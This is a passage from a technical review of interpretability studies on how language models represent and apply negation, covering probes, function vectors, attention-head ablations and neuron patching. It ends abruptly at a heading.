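Kletz and colleagues used probes to detect the presence of a word and compared their accuracy across the sentence. Tang and colleagues trained probes to label scope directly from the activations of their translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence. On English text, the probe reached an F1 of 74.7, lower than purpose-built systems that also received the cue's position and grammatical tags. On Chinese text, similar probes detected cues best in the lower layers and scope best in the upper ones, as expected if the network combines the cue with its surroundings layer by layer. But these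 probes had a hidden layer of 512 units, so they may have done some of the combining themselves.

BERT, RoBERTa and the translation encoder read text in both directions. These results don't carry over directly to the decoder-only models behind current chatbots, which read left to right and can't represent "who" and "did" as in scope until they reach "not".

### Scope as a task learned from examples

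*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested two decoder-only models, GPT-J-6B from 2021 and the more recent Qwen3-4B. Each prompt gave ten solved examples and no instructions, and the model had to continue the pattern on a new sentence. One task was to extract the negation cue, and another was to identify the scope of a marked cue, in four output formats. For "I do not call customer service often", the model had to copy out "not call customer service often", put brackets around the scope, give its last word, or label every token 0 or 1. Finding antonyms was a comparison task.

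The sentences came from reviews, and the scope always followed the cue, so simple rules can do quite well. The baselines were always answering "not", taking everything from the cue onwards as the scope, and giving the last word of the input. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 64.5 | 65.1 | none |
| Cue | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
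| Scope, copied out | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Scope, in brackets | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Last word of scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| Scope, labels of 0 and 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

Only Qwen3-4B clearly beat a baseline, and only when it copied out the scope or bracketed it. Its accuracy fell by more than half when it had to give just the scope's last word, even though identifying the whole scope also identifies its last word. The ability did not generalise across formats, though the models may have failed to work out what the examples were asking for.

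Yanaka and Yamamoto also looked for a function vector, a single vector that makes a model perform a task without examples. To build one, they recorded each attention head's output at the last token of prompts containing ten examples, and averaged it over many such prompts. They inserted each average into prompts without examples to see how much it raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the ten heads with the largest effects:

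function vector = average output of head 1 + ... + average output of head 10

They then added this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model processed a new sentence without examples. They also tried task vectors, which replace the whole residual stream at the last position with one from a prompt containing examples. They tested both kinds only on items the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so a vector that carried the whole task would score 100 per cent.

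The vectors for cue extraction reached about 90 per cent in GPT-J-6B and 80 per cent in Qwen3-4B. The vectors for scope reached between 0 and 50 per cent, with task vectors generally doing better than function vectors. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may have trouble recognising a task whose answer is several words long, or may not grasp scope from the examples. The first explanation can't fully account for the low scores, because the models also had difficulty giving just the last word of the scope.

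The success with cues may overstate the model's ability to find them. Since "not" is the right answer for 64.7 per cent of the test sentences, a vector that simply raised the score of "not" would do well without finding a cue in the sentence. The poor results for scope also leave open whether the model applies "not" to the right words, because marking the scope on request is a different ability. The ten heads carry a request to report something about negation, and may play no part when the model is only reading a negated sentence.

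### A proposed negation circuit in GPT-2 Small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, intervened on heads while the model processed negated text. GPT-2 Small is a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, covering subjects such as capitals, jobs and abilities. They measured the model's response with a Negation Effect Score (NES):

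NES = log P(target | affirmative prefix) − log P(target | negated prefix)

Both terms concern the same target word. The researchers treat a negative score as success and a positive one as failure. By that standard, the model failed on every sentence about capitals, where its mean score was 2.04.

Whether this convention makes sense depends on the target. The table uses invented probabilities for the target "France".

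| Probability after "Paris is the capital of" | Probability after "Paris is not the capital of" | NES | Verdict under the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 2.3 | failure |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | no distinction |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.7 | success |

A model that handles "not" correctly should make "France" less likely after it, as in the top row, but the convention counts this as a failure. The convention would suit a target such as "Germany", which makes the negated sentence true and the affirmative one false. Al Mofael and colleagues attribute positive scores to factual bias overriding the negation. But if a bias towards "France" completely overrode "not", the two probabilities would be equal and the score would be 0. With factual targets, a mean of 2.04 would suggest that the model does respond to negation.

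For the interventions, they used sentences about abilities, with phrases such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". The correct score is even less clear here, since logic doesn't determine whether "jump" is more likely after "can" or "cannot". They replaced activations at the end of the negated prefix with those from the affirmative one, and found the largest effects in a few heads in layers 4 to 6. Setting these heads' outputs to zero raised the score, which they interpret as weaker sensitivity to negation. Ablating randomly chosen heads had little effect.

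Al Mofael and colleagues then inserted the heads' activations from the affirmative run, which they call a rescue. This makthe procedure another patch, whereas a rescue normally restores what the ablation removed to check whether the original behaviour returns. The score rose further instead of returning to its starting point. The researchers accept that this isn't a recovery, and interpret it as evidence that the heads carry an affirmative signal.

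The definition of the score makes that interpretation doubtful. Replacing every activation in the negated run with its affirmative counterpart would make the two probabilities equal and bring the score to 0. The mean score for this template was positive, at 0.96, so a patch that made the negated run more like the affirmative one should lower it on average. A rise means the target became less likely after the negated prefix, which moved its probability further from the affirmative one.

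The effect also reversed on outside data. *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (2023) introduced xNot360, a set of 360 samples for testing whether models detect negation. Al Mofael and colleagues converted its sentence pairs into prefixes and targets. Ablating the same heads lowered the mean score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting affirmative activations raised it to 0.764. The researchers treat a lower score as better handling of negation, so by their measure, removing the supposed negation circuit slightly improved the model's performance on it. They suggest that the heads may interact differently with natural text, but changes this small are weak evidence either way.

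The experiments show that ablating the selected heads affects the target's probability more than ablating random heads does. But the researchers ablated them only in negated runs, so the heads might carry information that the model needs just as much for affirmative sentences. The tests also did not vary what "not" applied to, so they provide no evidence about scope.

### Testing whether the scope matters to the output

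The output of translation models gives some indirect evidence that they use information about scope. When Tang and colleagues checked translations by hand, they found that fewer than 1 per cent of negations had a cue that was translated correctly but attached to the wrong words. In one such error, a Chinese phrase meaning roughly "not meet for a week" became "no one could meet for a week". Attaching the cue correctly so often would be difficult without some information about which words it governs, although the word order of the source sentence partly indicates where the cue belongs.

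A more controlled test changes one negation and leaves the rest of the text the same. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models three statements of the form "John did not visit PlaceA", followed by a claim that matched only one of them. The model had to decide whether the claim was true, false or undetermined. The researchers added or removed "not" in one statement at a time and measured the change in the score of "true" minus the score of "false". In Qwen3-8B, the change averaged 14.29 when they altered the matching statement and 0.39 when they altered one of the others. In Phi-4 Mini Instruct, the figures were 10.19 and 0.66. A model that only detected whether "not" appeared somewhere in the prompt would not show this difference.

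The result shows that these two models associate negations with the right statements. But each statement describes a separate event, so a mechanism that tracked clauses or nearby words could produce the same result. Four of the seven models that Doan and colleagues tested were below 60 per cent accuracy when no statement matched the claim, so some models of similar size lack even this limited ability.

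Changing the polarity of one verb's activation could test scope more directly. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) describe most of the method this would need in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. They subtracted the average activation at affirmative verbs from the average at negated ones to get a negation direction, then added it while a model translated an affirmative sentence. Across six open models translating from English, this inserted a negation into 87 to 99 per cent of the translations. Subtracting the direction removed the negation from 77 to 95 per cent of translations of negated sentences.

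These models use polarity information when they translate, but the experiment does not show whether the position of that information determines what they negate. The researchers changed every token of the source sentence, or every token of the main clause in longer sentences. For the man and the bill, one could add the direction only at "paid" and check whether the translation says that he did not pay, while still saying that he did not smile. If position does matter, subtracting the direction only at "smile" should produce a translation in which he smiled and still paid.

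## Completing "an X that is not Y"

In the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "not" applies to only one phrase, so its scope is easy to find, but the model still has to get from "not an amphibian" to a suitable next word. Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 pairs of prompts like this by hand, used GPT-4 to expand the set to 162, and put each pair into four templates, which gave 648 entries. The subjects include animals, vegetables, festivals, cities and programming languages.

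Each entry pairs a negated prompt with an affirmative one that replaces "not" with "indeed", and gives a one-word answer for each. The answer to "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" is "frog", and the answer to the negated version is "dog". Another template begins a list with "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:". The researchers tested six open-weight models with roughly 7 billion parameters each, using the versions from before instruction tuning.

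A model could complete "an animal that is not an amphibian" with "dog" in two ways. Under the suppression hypothesis, "animal" raises the scores of animals in general, and the model then lowers the scores of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, the model first forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which combines with "animal" to raise the scores of animals that are not amphibians.

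Earlier work on attention heads favoured the suppression hypothesis. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of whatever word it attends to. In 78.24 per cent of the cases where this head attended strongly to a word in ordinary web text, that word was among the ten it suppressed most. Such a head would not be enough here, because lowering the score of "amphibian" does not change the score of "frog". The suppression hypothesis requires the model to lower the scores of a whole class of words that do not appear in the prompt.

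### Sensitive but wrong

Let D be the logit of the answer that suits the negated prompt minus the logit of the answer that suits the affirmative one, for example "dog" minus "frog". Zhou and colleagues use it to define three measures:

- Positive accuracy is the share of affirmative prompts for which D is below 0.
- Negative accuracy is the share of negated prompts for which D is above 0.
- Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which D is higher for the negated prompt than for the affirmative one.

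The table works through two entries with invented values.

| Answers compared | D, affirmative prompt | D, negated prompt | Negated prompt right? | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog and frog | −6 | −1 | no | yes |
| iron and oxygen | −4 | +2 | yes | yes |

Positive accuracy and sensitivity are both 100 per cent, and negative accuracy is 50 per cent. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so in the top row "frog" is about 403 times as probable as "dog" after the affirmative prompt and about 2.7 times as probable after the negated one. The "not" removes most of the preference for "frog", but the model still gets the answer wrong.

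The real models behaved much like this example. All accuracies in the next table are percentages, and the last two columns give the results of an ablation described below.

| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy after ablation | Ablation starts at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
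| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

The choice of answers does not explain the gap. When the researchers gave each prompt several right and wrong answers and averaged their logits, negative accuracy rose only to between 52.8 and 64.2 per cent, and sensitivity stayed above 97 per cent. They also replaced the answers with randomly chosen words 500 times, and the average shift in D was always smaller than with the real answers.

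Sensitivity, however, is an easy test to pass. Any rise in D counts, however small, so a model that only became less certain after "not" would score well. The "indeed" in the affirmative prompts might also make "frog" slightly more probable, in which case "not" would account for only part of the difference. High sensitivity means that the models respond to the change of wording, which they could do without anything resembling a rule.

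### Shortcut heads

Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to attention in the later layers. Their Attention Sink method stops heads at the last token from taking in information from the rest of the prompt. They applied it to every layer from a chosen one to the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, starting at layer 17 raised accuracy on negative prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent, and all six models improved. Accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its usual level by these layers, so the ablation barely reduced it.

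The researchers call the heads responsible "shortcut heads". These heads promote words that often occur with the negated concept, whether or not "not" is present, which leads to completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". In Llama-3.1-8B, they seem to be near the middle of the network. Ablating a few layers at a time around layer 17 improved the answers, while ablating much later layers made little difference.

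The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts on which they report the results. The models also still completed about a third of the negated prompts incorrectly. Either their handling of negation fails on these prompts, or the ablation leaves some of the interference in place.

The researchers also tried reading the answer from an intermediate layer with the logit lens, which skips all later layers. This helped Mistral nearly as much, raising its negative accuracy to 61.6 per cent, but Llama-3.1-8B reached only 53.6 per cent. This is probably because skipping a layer removes its MLP as well as its attention. If Llama's later MLPs help to produce the right answer, as results below suggest, the logit lens removes their contribution along with the shortcuts.

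Negative accuracy near 50 per cent could also mean that the models were guessing. To check, Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. Negative accuracy dropped steeply early on, then recovered and levelled off. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50 per cent throughout, so the drop points to a systematic preference for the wrong answer. We would expect this if the model learned that frogs go with amphibians before it gave enough weight to "not". The model was already sensitive to negation early on, so this sensitivity and the shortcut seem to have coexisted for most of training. Accuracy alone can't show when the shortcut heads formed.

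### From "not" to an answer

Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B produces the correct answers. By layer 4, a probe can detect "not" at the last token of the negated phrase. In a two-dimensional plot of layer 11 activations for matched prompts, adding "not" moved the activations in roughly the same direction, whatever the phrase. The vector for "not gas" may therefore be close to the vector for "gas" plus a vector for "not". Such a sum contains both pieces of information but does not yet combine them to favour "iron" over "oxygen".

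The combined content of "not" and "gas" appears at the last token. When the prompt contains "not gas", attention outputs near layer 14, the region that matters most for correct answers, promote "solid". The network has therefore done more than add the two words' representations, either in this attention step or earlier.

MLPs at the position of "gas" may have built a new representation of "not gas", which the heads then copy to the end. Or the heads may have a fixed mapping from "gas" to "solid", with "not" affecting only how strongly they attend to "gas". A head with fixed attention weights can't combine "not" and "gas" alone, because its output is then almost a linear function of the vectors it reads, so it would write roughly the sum of what it writes for each word. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities, although only the first involves a representation of "not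 gas" before the content reaches the end of the prompt. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, which examines factual prompts in Gemma-3 and Qwen3, reports a similar order, in which negation first merges with information about the relation and then passes to the final position in middle-to-late layers.

To find out what happens after layer 14, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much each component adds to D:

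contribution = component's output · (output vector for "dog" − output vector for "frog")

They computed each component's contribution to D in the negated run and subtracted its contribution in the affirmative run. If an MLP adds 1.5 to D in the negated run and 0.2 in the affirmative one, its score is 1.3. They repeated the calculation with an ablated run in place of the affirmative one and kept the MLPs that ranked in the top ten both times. These MLPs were roughly in layers 17 to 25.

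An MLP's output usually mixes many things, so the researchers broke it down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors, often called features. Applying the logit lens to a feature shows which words it promotes.

| Negated phrase | Word promoted by attention in the middle layers | Words promoted by a later MLP feature |
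|---|---|---|
| not biodegradable | remaining | plastic, trash, litter |
| not in Asia | America | London, Paris, England, USA |
| not gases at room temperature | solid | metal, silver |

For operating systems that are not open source, a feature at layer 21 promotes "Windows" and ".exe". These examples fit the proposed sequence, but they are the successes of a small manual search. The researchers inspected about 50 features for each of about 20 samples, or roughly 1,000 in total, and found 13 interpretable features that promoted suitable words, in 8 of the samples. In the other samples, the features made no sense or the effect came from the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The role of the later MLPs as a group is therefore better supported than the account of what they do for any particular word.

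### Counting construction and suppression

To find out how often each mechanism occurs, Zhou and colleagues recorded the ten words that the attention output promoted most at each layer from 10 to 18, for every negated prompt. They then had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, mark the words related to "not Y". It marked at least one word for more than 80 per cent of the prompts. They did the same with the ten words suppressed most at each layer and found words related to Y, such as "Europeans" for "Europe", for more than 30 per cent of the prompts. Both counts were highest at layer 14. The researchers conclude that the model uses both mechanisms and that construction matters more.

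The match with layer 14 is good evidence that these words are related to how the model answers, but the two percentages do not measure the relative strength of the mechanisms. Under the labelling instructions, a word counted if it was an antonym of Y, was logically incompatible with Y or strongly implied "not Y". Far more words meet one of these conditions than are related to Y, so the first count would tend to be higher even if the mechanisms were equally common. Each prompt also offered 90 chances to find a qualifying word, and was counted if it had at least one.

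A more serious problem is that the suppression hypothesis also predicts many of these words. Its first step raises the scores of animals in general, and most animals are not amphibians. If "dog" appears near the top of the list, a labeller following these instructions could count it as evidence for construction, even though the model may only have retrieved animals. Labelling the affirmative prompts in the same way would provide a baseline, but the reported counts cover only negated ones. "Solid" and "inland" are harder to explain by suppression, since they describe a category and not a member of X. However, the labelling instructions gave both words, along with "American", as examples of good evidence, so the labeller's agreement on these cases adds no further evidence.

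The lower count for suppression may be an underestimate. If the heads that normally retrieve "frog" do so less strongly when the prompt contains "not", "frog" loses support without appearing among the most suppressed words. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) argues from factual questions that models do rely on reducing support in this way.

### Why "solid" does not follow from "not gas"

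The labeller accepted three kinds of evidence, all of them words that imply "not Y" or nearly do. The model goes the other way, from "not gas" to "solid". That step is invalid because "gas" and "solid" are contraries, so something can be neither. It needs the two further premises marked in the table, where G, L and S stand for "it is a gas", "it is a liquid" and "it is a solid".

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
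|---|---|---|
| 1 | G ∨ L ∨ S | extra premise: these are the only options |
| 2 | ¬G | given |
| 3 | L ∨ S | from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬L | extra premise: the context rules out liquids |
| 5 | S | from 3 and 4 |

Lines 3 and 5 both use disjunctive syllogism, the pattern a listener uses to get from "I don't think it will rain" to "I think it won't". Horn notes in *On the Contrary* that denials can also become contraries as a language changes. For instance, the French *il ne faut pas partir* literally means "one need not leave" but has come to mean "one must not leave".

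The other examples need different premises. Getting from "not in Asia" to "America" requires a list of the continents and a reason to exclude all the others. Getting from "not near the ocean" to "inland" requires only that every place is either near the ocean or inland, which is close to the definition of "inland". The contrary and the contradictory of "near the ocean" are therefore nearly the same, so we can't tell from the answer "inland" which of them the model has represented.

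The model's answers can still be correct. Iron, for instance, is a valid example of a thing that is not a gas. An example only has to fit the description, not follow from it. A model could therefore do well on this dataset by replacing each negated concept with a common contrary and naming something that fits the contrary.

Substituting a contrary, such as "solid" for "not gas", would fail where a correct answer falls outside the contrary. Mercury is a liquid at room temperature, so "mercury" and "iron" both correctly complete "An element that is not a gas at room temperature is". If the attention output near layer 14 represents "not gas", ablating it should reduce the advantage of both words over "oxygen". If it represents "solid", the ablation should mainly affect "iron". Zhou and colleagues collected several correct answers per prompt for their patching experiments but averaged over them,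 which would hide this difference.

In the geographical example, "America" is at the top of the list, but it may be only the nearest single word for something more general in the attention output. The later MLP feature for "not in Asia" promotes "London" and "Paris", which fit "not in Asia" but not "America". This is weak evidence, and the feature could instead represent the West, which people also commonly contrast with Asia.

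Human readers also infer antonyms from negations, though not uniformly. Linguists expect the inference to be stronger for positive adjectives, so "not happy" should suggest "unhappy" more than "not unhappy" suggests "happy". *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* (2024) tests whether language models capture this contrast. It attributes part of the pattern in the models to word frequency and finds that the models do not meet more general expectations, including that negation reverses an adjective's effect. A model that goes from "not gas" to "solid" may therefore have learned a frequent association without the assumption that would justify the inference for a person.

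### Antonym heads

One component that could produce such a step is an attention head that maps words to their antonyms. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, looked for heads like this in six models without running the models on any text. For each head, they multiplied three matrices:

M = E · W · U

E contains the initial vector of every token in the vocabulary, W is the transformation that the head applies to whatever it attends to, and U is the model's output matrix. Each row of M shows how strongly the head would promote every possible word when attending to a given word. In the Llama models, a head's antonym score is the share of word pairs for which the antonym is among the 25 words the head promotes most. A head was classified as implementing a relation if its score for that relation reached 15 per cent.

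They then checked the scores against the heads' behaviour on prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by the word. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation for antonyms was 0.90 when each head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.86 with its normal attention. Depending on the model, between 20 and 36 per cent of the heads they classified implemented at least one relation that suppresses related words. Zhou and colleagues point out that language models therefore contain suitable parts for both construction and suppression.

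It is less clear whether the models use these parts for negation. An antonym head maps "hot" to "cold" whenever it attends to "hot", with or without a "not" in the text. To contribute to negation, it would have to attend more to negated words than to others, or later layers would have to use its output only after "not". Either mechanism would be a local operation that combines a stored list of opposites with a switch controlled by negation.

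"America" is not an antonym of "Asia" in the usual sense, so the attention near layer 14 does not seem to be limited to stored antonym pairs. It could still rely on a larger set of stored associations, including one from each continent to a familiar alternative. Elhelo and Geva's method cannot show whether it does, because the method detects only operations that pairs of single tokens can express. It would identify a head that could negate any concept only as an antonym head.

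Elhelo and Geva also removed heads to see which abilities the model lost. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads for capitals reduced accuracy on questions about capitals from 97 per cent to 0, while removing random heads left it at 95. The ten relations they tested this way do not include antonyms, so there is stronger evidence that antonym heads produce antonyms than that a model depends on them. Neither study tests whether antonym heads are among the heads that carry "solid" to the end of the prompt.

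## Answering negated factual questions

Unlike the prompt about amphibians, "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't name what the answer must avoid, so a model can deliberately exclude Madrid only if it recalls that Madrid is the capital. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues published a study of how models answer such questions. Most of it concerns the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3-12B, a 48-layer open-weight model from Google.

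The question "What is the capital of Spain?" has one correct answer, Madrid. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", anything except Madrid is correct, including Paris, Barcelona and things that aren't cities. A model using a rule of exclusion would find the capital and then give any other answer. But correct answers don't show that a model does this, because one that always answered "Paris" would be right about every country except France.

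### How often models repeat the original answer

The benchmark draws on six existing collections. Two cover real-world facts such as capitals and occupations, two cover invented people and places, and two ask about images. Yoon and colleagues wrote rules that insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question. They then had GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, reject any negated question that was ungrammatical or ambiguous, or in which the negation did not apply to the whole question. Most of the questions rejected for the last reason contained "never", which can also mean "at no time". This filtering left 105,048 of 126,756 pairs.

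They counted repetitions only where the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. Gemma 3-12B did so for just 21.9 per cent of the test questions from PopQA, the largest collection. The models they tested each repeated between 37 and 71 per cent of these correct answers when the question was negated. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 52.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model from Anthropic, 39.7 per cent. For these two models, the researchers examined only the answers, not the internals. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, had already described the problem and named it "negation blindness".

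GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether two answers, including its own, were the same. In a check on Gemma 3-12B's answers, its verdicts on repetition agreed with the majority of three human annotators 98 per cent of the time, so the repetition rates are probably sound. They don't measure correctness exactly, because a changed answer can still be wrong, for example if a person has two occupations and the model switches from one to the other. The researchers separately checked whether the new answer was of an appropriate kind. "Bananas" would fail that check, although it is logically correct. Gemma 3-12B's answers passed 99.7 per cent of the time on PopQA and 96.6 per cent on the other collections.

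### From "not" to the end of the question

To trace how negation affects the answer, Yoon and colleagues took cases in which the model had switched to an alternative. They measured the gap between the log probabilities of the original answer and the alternative. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 10 in the ordinary question and trails it by 6 in the negated one. If an intervention on the negated run reduces the deficit to 2, it has undone 4 points of the 16-point shift, or 25 per cent.

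They then patched what attention carries from one group of words to another, four layers at a time, using values from the ordinary question. The table gives the largest effect for each route in Gemma 3-12B, with layers numbered from 0.

| Route | Layers | Gap closed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| From the negation to words naming the answer category | 8–11 | 15.1 |
| From the category words to the last position | 22–25 | 21.9 |
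| From other words to the last position | 22–25 | 21.9 |
| From words that supply the answer to the last position | 28–31 | 15.6 |
| From the negation directly to the last position | any | 1.3 |

In the example, the category word is "capital" and the word that supplies the answer is presumably "Spain". The direct route from "not" has little effect, so the negation must act mostly through other words in the question. Each row comes from a separate experiment, however, so the rows may not form a single chain. Other words also matter as much as the category words in the second step.

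*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, argues from its own interventions that models don't process negation by flipping the answer late, at the final position. In the first step it describes, negation merges with information about the relation. This may well be the same as the first step here, since "capital" names both the relation between Madrid and Spain and the kind of answer required.

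Negation changes the activation at the last position in a similar way across questions. For each pair of questions, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the activation for the ordinary question from the activation for the negated one, then compared each difference with the average difference. At layer 22, the mean cosine similarity was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Inserting any extra word might shift activations consistently, so this figure alone doesn't show that the shift affects the answer. The researchers therefore subtracted the average difference from the activations in the negated runs, which restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases in Gemma 3-12B.

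Results for other models were weaker. In the main comparison, the researchers fixed one layer per model and subtracted the average shift once.

| Model | Layer | Original answer before removal (per cent) | Original answer after removal (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1 | 11.6 |

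The third column should be close to 0, because the model had changed its answer in all these cases. The 19.6 per cent for Llama suggests that either the reruns or the matching of answers was unreliable. Layer 24 was also a poor choice for Llama and Qwen, because removing the shift affected the gap most at layers 13 and 18 respectively. In a later test on the two factual collections, the researchers removed the shift at layer 14 of Llama and kept removing it while the model wrote its answer. This closed 21.0 per cent of the gap, compared with 32.3 per cent in Gemma 3-12B and 5.0 per cent in Qwen at layer 16. The shared shift therefore affects the preferences of all four models, but most of the effect of negation in Qwen must come from some other mechanism.

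A shift that is the same for Spain and France can record that the question is negated, like *n* in the formula for "not", but it can't specify which city to exclude. If it acted directly on the output, it would change the score of "Madrid" by the same amount in both questions, and the same is true of "Paris". Any exclusion of the right city has to come from how later layers respond to the shift.

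### What the later layers do

Yoon and colleagues report that, in the later layers, some attention heads retrieve the original answer less strongly, others maintain or increase support for the category as a whole, and certain MLP neurons promote particular candidates within it.

The best example of weaker retrieval is head 13 in layer 31 of Gemma 3-12B. When the model successfully changed its answer to a negated factual question, this head's attention to the words that supply the original answer fell from 36.3 per cent to 8.6 per cent. *How Language Models Compute Negation* also found that negation reduces attention to the subject, which in the example is "Spain". Attending less to "Spain" weakens "Madrid", and attending less to "France" weakens "Paris", so the model doesn't need to represent either city as the one to exclude.

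However, the individual head has little effect. When the researchers restored what it had carried from the answer-supplying words, the original answer became only about 14 per cent more probable, and the gap closed by 0.8 per cent. Restoring the full outputs of the five heads whose attention changed most closed 21.4 per cent of the gap, compared with 2.1 per cent for random heads, but this also restored everything else those heads carried.

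The evidence for category heads comes partly from the logit lens, which shows one head promoting "color", "colour" and "pigment" on a question about colour. Another, head 8 in layer 25, supports candidates of the right kind about equally with and without negation. Removing this head made the original answer about four times as probable and the alternative less probable. If the head only supported candidates of the right kind, removing it should have affected both answers similarly. It therefore also works against the original answer, so the division between retrieval heads and category heads is not entirely clean.

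The MLP neurons have the largest effects. The researchers ranked 353,280 neurons by how much their changes under negation favoured the alternative over the original answer, and selected the top 256. Resetting these to their values from the ordinary question made the original answer about 58 times as probable and the alternative about one-twelfth as probable. This closed 24.7 per cent of the gap, while resetting random neurons closed 0.1 per cent. Resetting the five heads as well as the selected neurons closed 35.2 per cent, so about two-thirds of the effect of negation lies outside the selected components.

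Which neurons matter depends heavily on what the question is about. When Yoon and colleagues selected the top 256 neurons separately for each relation, such as capital or occupation, an average of only 21.5 per cent were also in the overall list. We would expect more overlap if one set of neurons carried out a general "not" operation. The low overlap is consistent with a common signal that triggers different, more local responses for different kinds of question.

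These responses do depend on the shared shift. After removing the shift from Gemma 3-12B, the researchers restored the selected heads and neurons to the values they normally take under negation. This cut the share of original answers from 56.6 to 17.4 per cent, a far larger drop than when they restored random components.

### Exclusion and stock alternatives

The subspace experiments come closest to testing whether the model excludes the original answer. Yoon and colleagues used distributed alignment search on ordinary questions to find two four-dimensional subspaces of the activation at the last position. The first had to control which answer the model preferred within a category. Replacing it in the question about Spain with its counterpart from the question about France should move the model from "Madrid" towards "Paris". The second had to control the category, so swapping it should make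 the model favour, for example, sports over cities.

In Gemma 3-12B, swapping the first part closed 32 to 38 per cent of the gap for cities, people, religions and sports, while swapping random parts of the same size closed at most 0.2 per cent. Swapping the second part shifted the preferred category by 74.3 per cent on the corresponding measure, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 32.5 to 104.2. It had little effect on which answer the model preferred within a category.

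The researchers then kept both parts fixed and compared negated questions with ordinary ones. Negation left the category part largely unchanged but moved the candidate part in a similar direction for all questions in a category, even when their original answers differed. Pushing the activation further in that direction favoured the answer the model gave most often to negated questions in that category.

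A rule of exclusion would move the model away from "Madrid" when the question is about Spain and away from "Paris" when it is about France, which a shared direction towards one favourite doesn't do. The result isn't conclusive, because the candidate part controls only about a third of the preference between answers, and exclusion could happen in the rest. But together with weaker retrieval, it suggests a mechanism that could produce both right answers and repetitions. The table illustrates this mechanism with invented scores. "Paris" starts with 4 points as the favourite capital and "Madrid" with 2, and retrieval adds points to whichever city is the original answer.

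| Negated question | Points still added by retrieval | Paris | Madrid | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not the capital of Spain | 1 | 4 | 3 | Paris, right |
| Not the capital of Spain | 3 | 4 | 5 | Madrid, repeated |
| Not the capital of France | 1 | 5 | 2 | Paris, repeated |
| Not the capital of France | 0 | 4 | 2 | Paris, repeated |

In the last row, the model no longer retrieves the answer at all but still repeats it, because "Paris" is also the stock alternative. Yoon and colleagues found signs of this in the models' answers. When the original answer was also the most frequent answer under negation, Gemma 3-12B changed it in 34.2 per cent of cases, compared with 53.2 per cent otherwise. The difference went in the same direction in 42 of 44 combinations of model and collection. However, part of it may come from how they grouped the cases. If they included repeated answers when finding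 the most frequent one, an answer that a model often repeats is more likely to fall in the first group.

One finding fits exclusion better. Doubling the changes that negation causes in the selected neurons made the original answer nearly 4,000 times less probable, but the alternative only about three times less probable. The neurons may lower the original answer specifically, or they may lower most of the category in favour of a few favoured answers. Checking whether they lower "Madrid" more than "Rome" when the question is about Spain would help distinguish these possibilities.

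A negated question has many correct answers, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model has excluded the original answer. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3-12B on negated questions to give alternatives taken from other questions about the same relation. On PopQA, the share of answers that changed rose from 58.1 to 96.8 per cent, but a single answer now made up about 92 per cent of replies within an average group. When that answer was also the original one, the fine-tuned model changed it in only 18.8 per cent of cases, less often than before fine-tuning.

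Questions with a single right answer would be more informative. "Which is not the capital of Spain, Madrid or Paris?" and the same question about France have opposite answers, so a model that always prefers "Paris" would get one of them wrong. An experimenter could also swap two people's relatives in the text of PhantomWiki, a collection of invented facts, and check whether the name the model excludes changes accordingly. That would be a version of Davies's test of revision.

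### Confidence and failure

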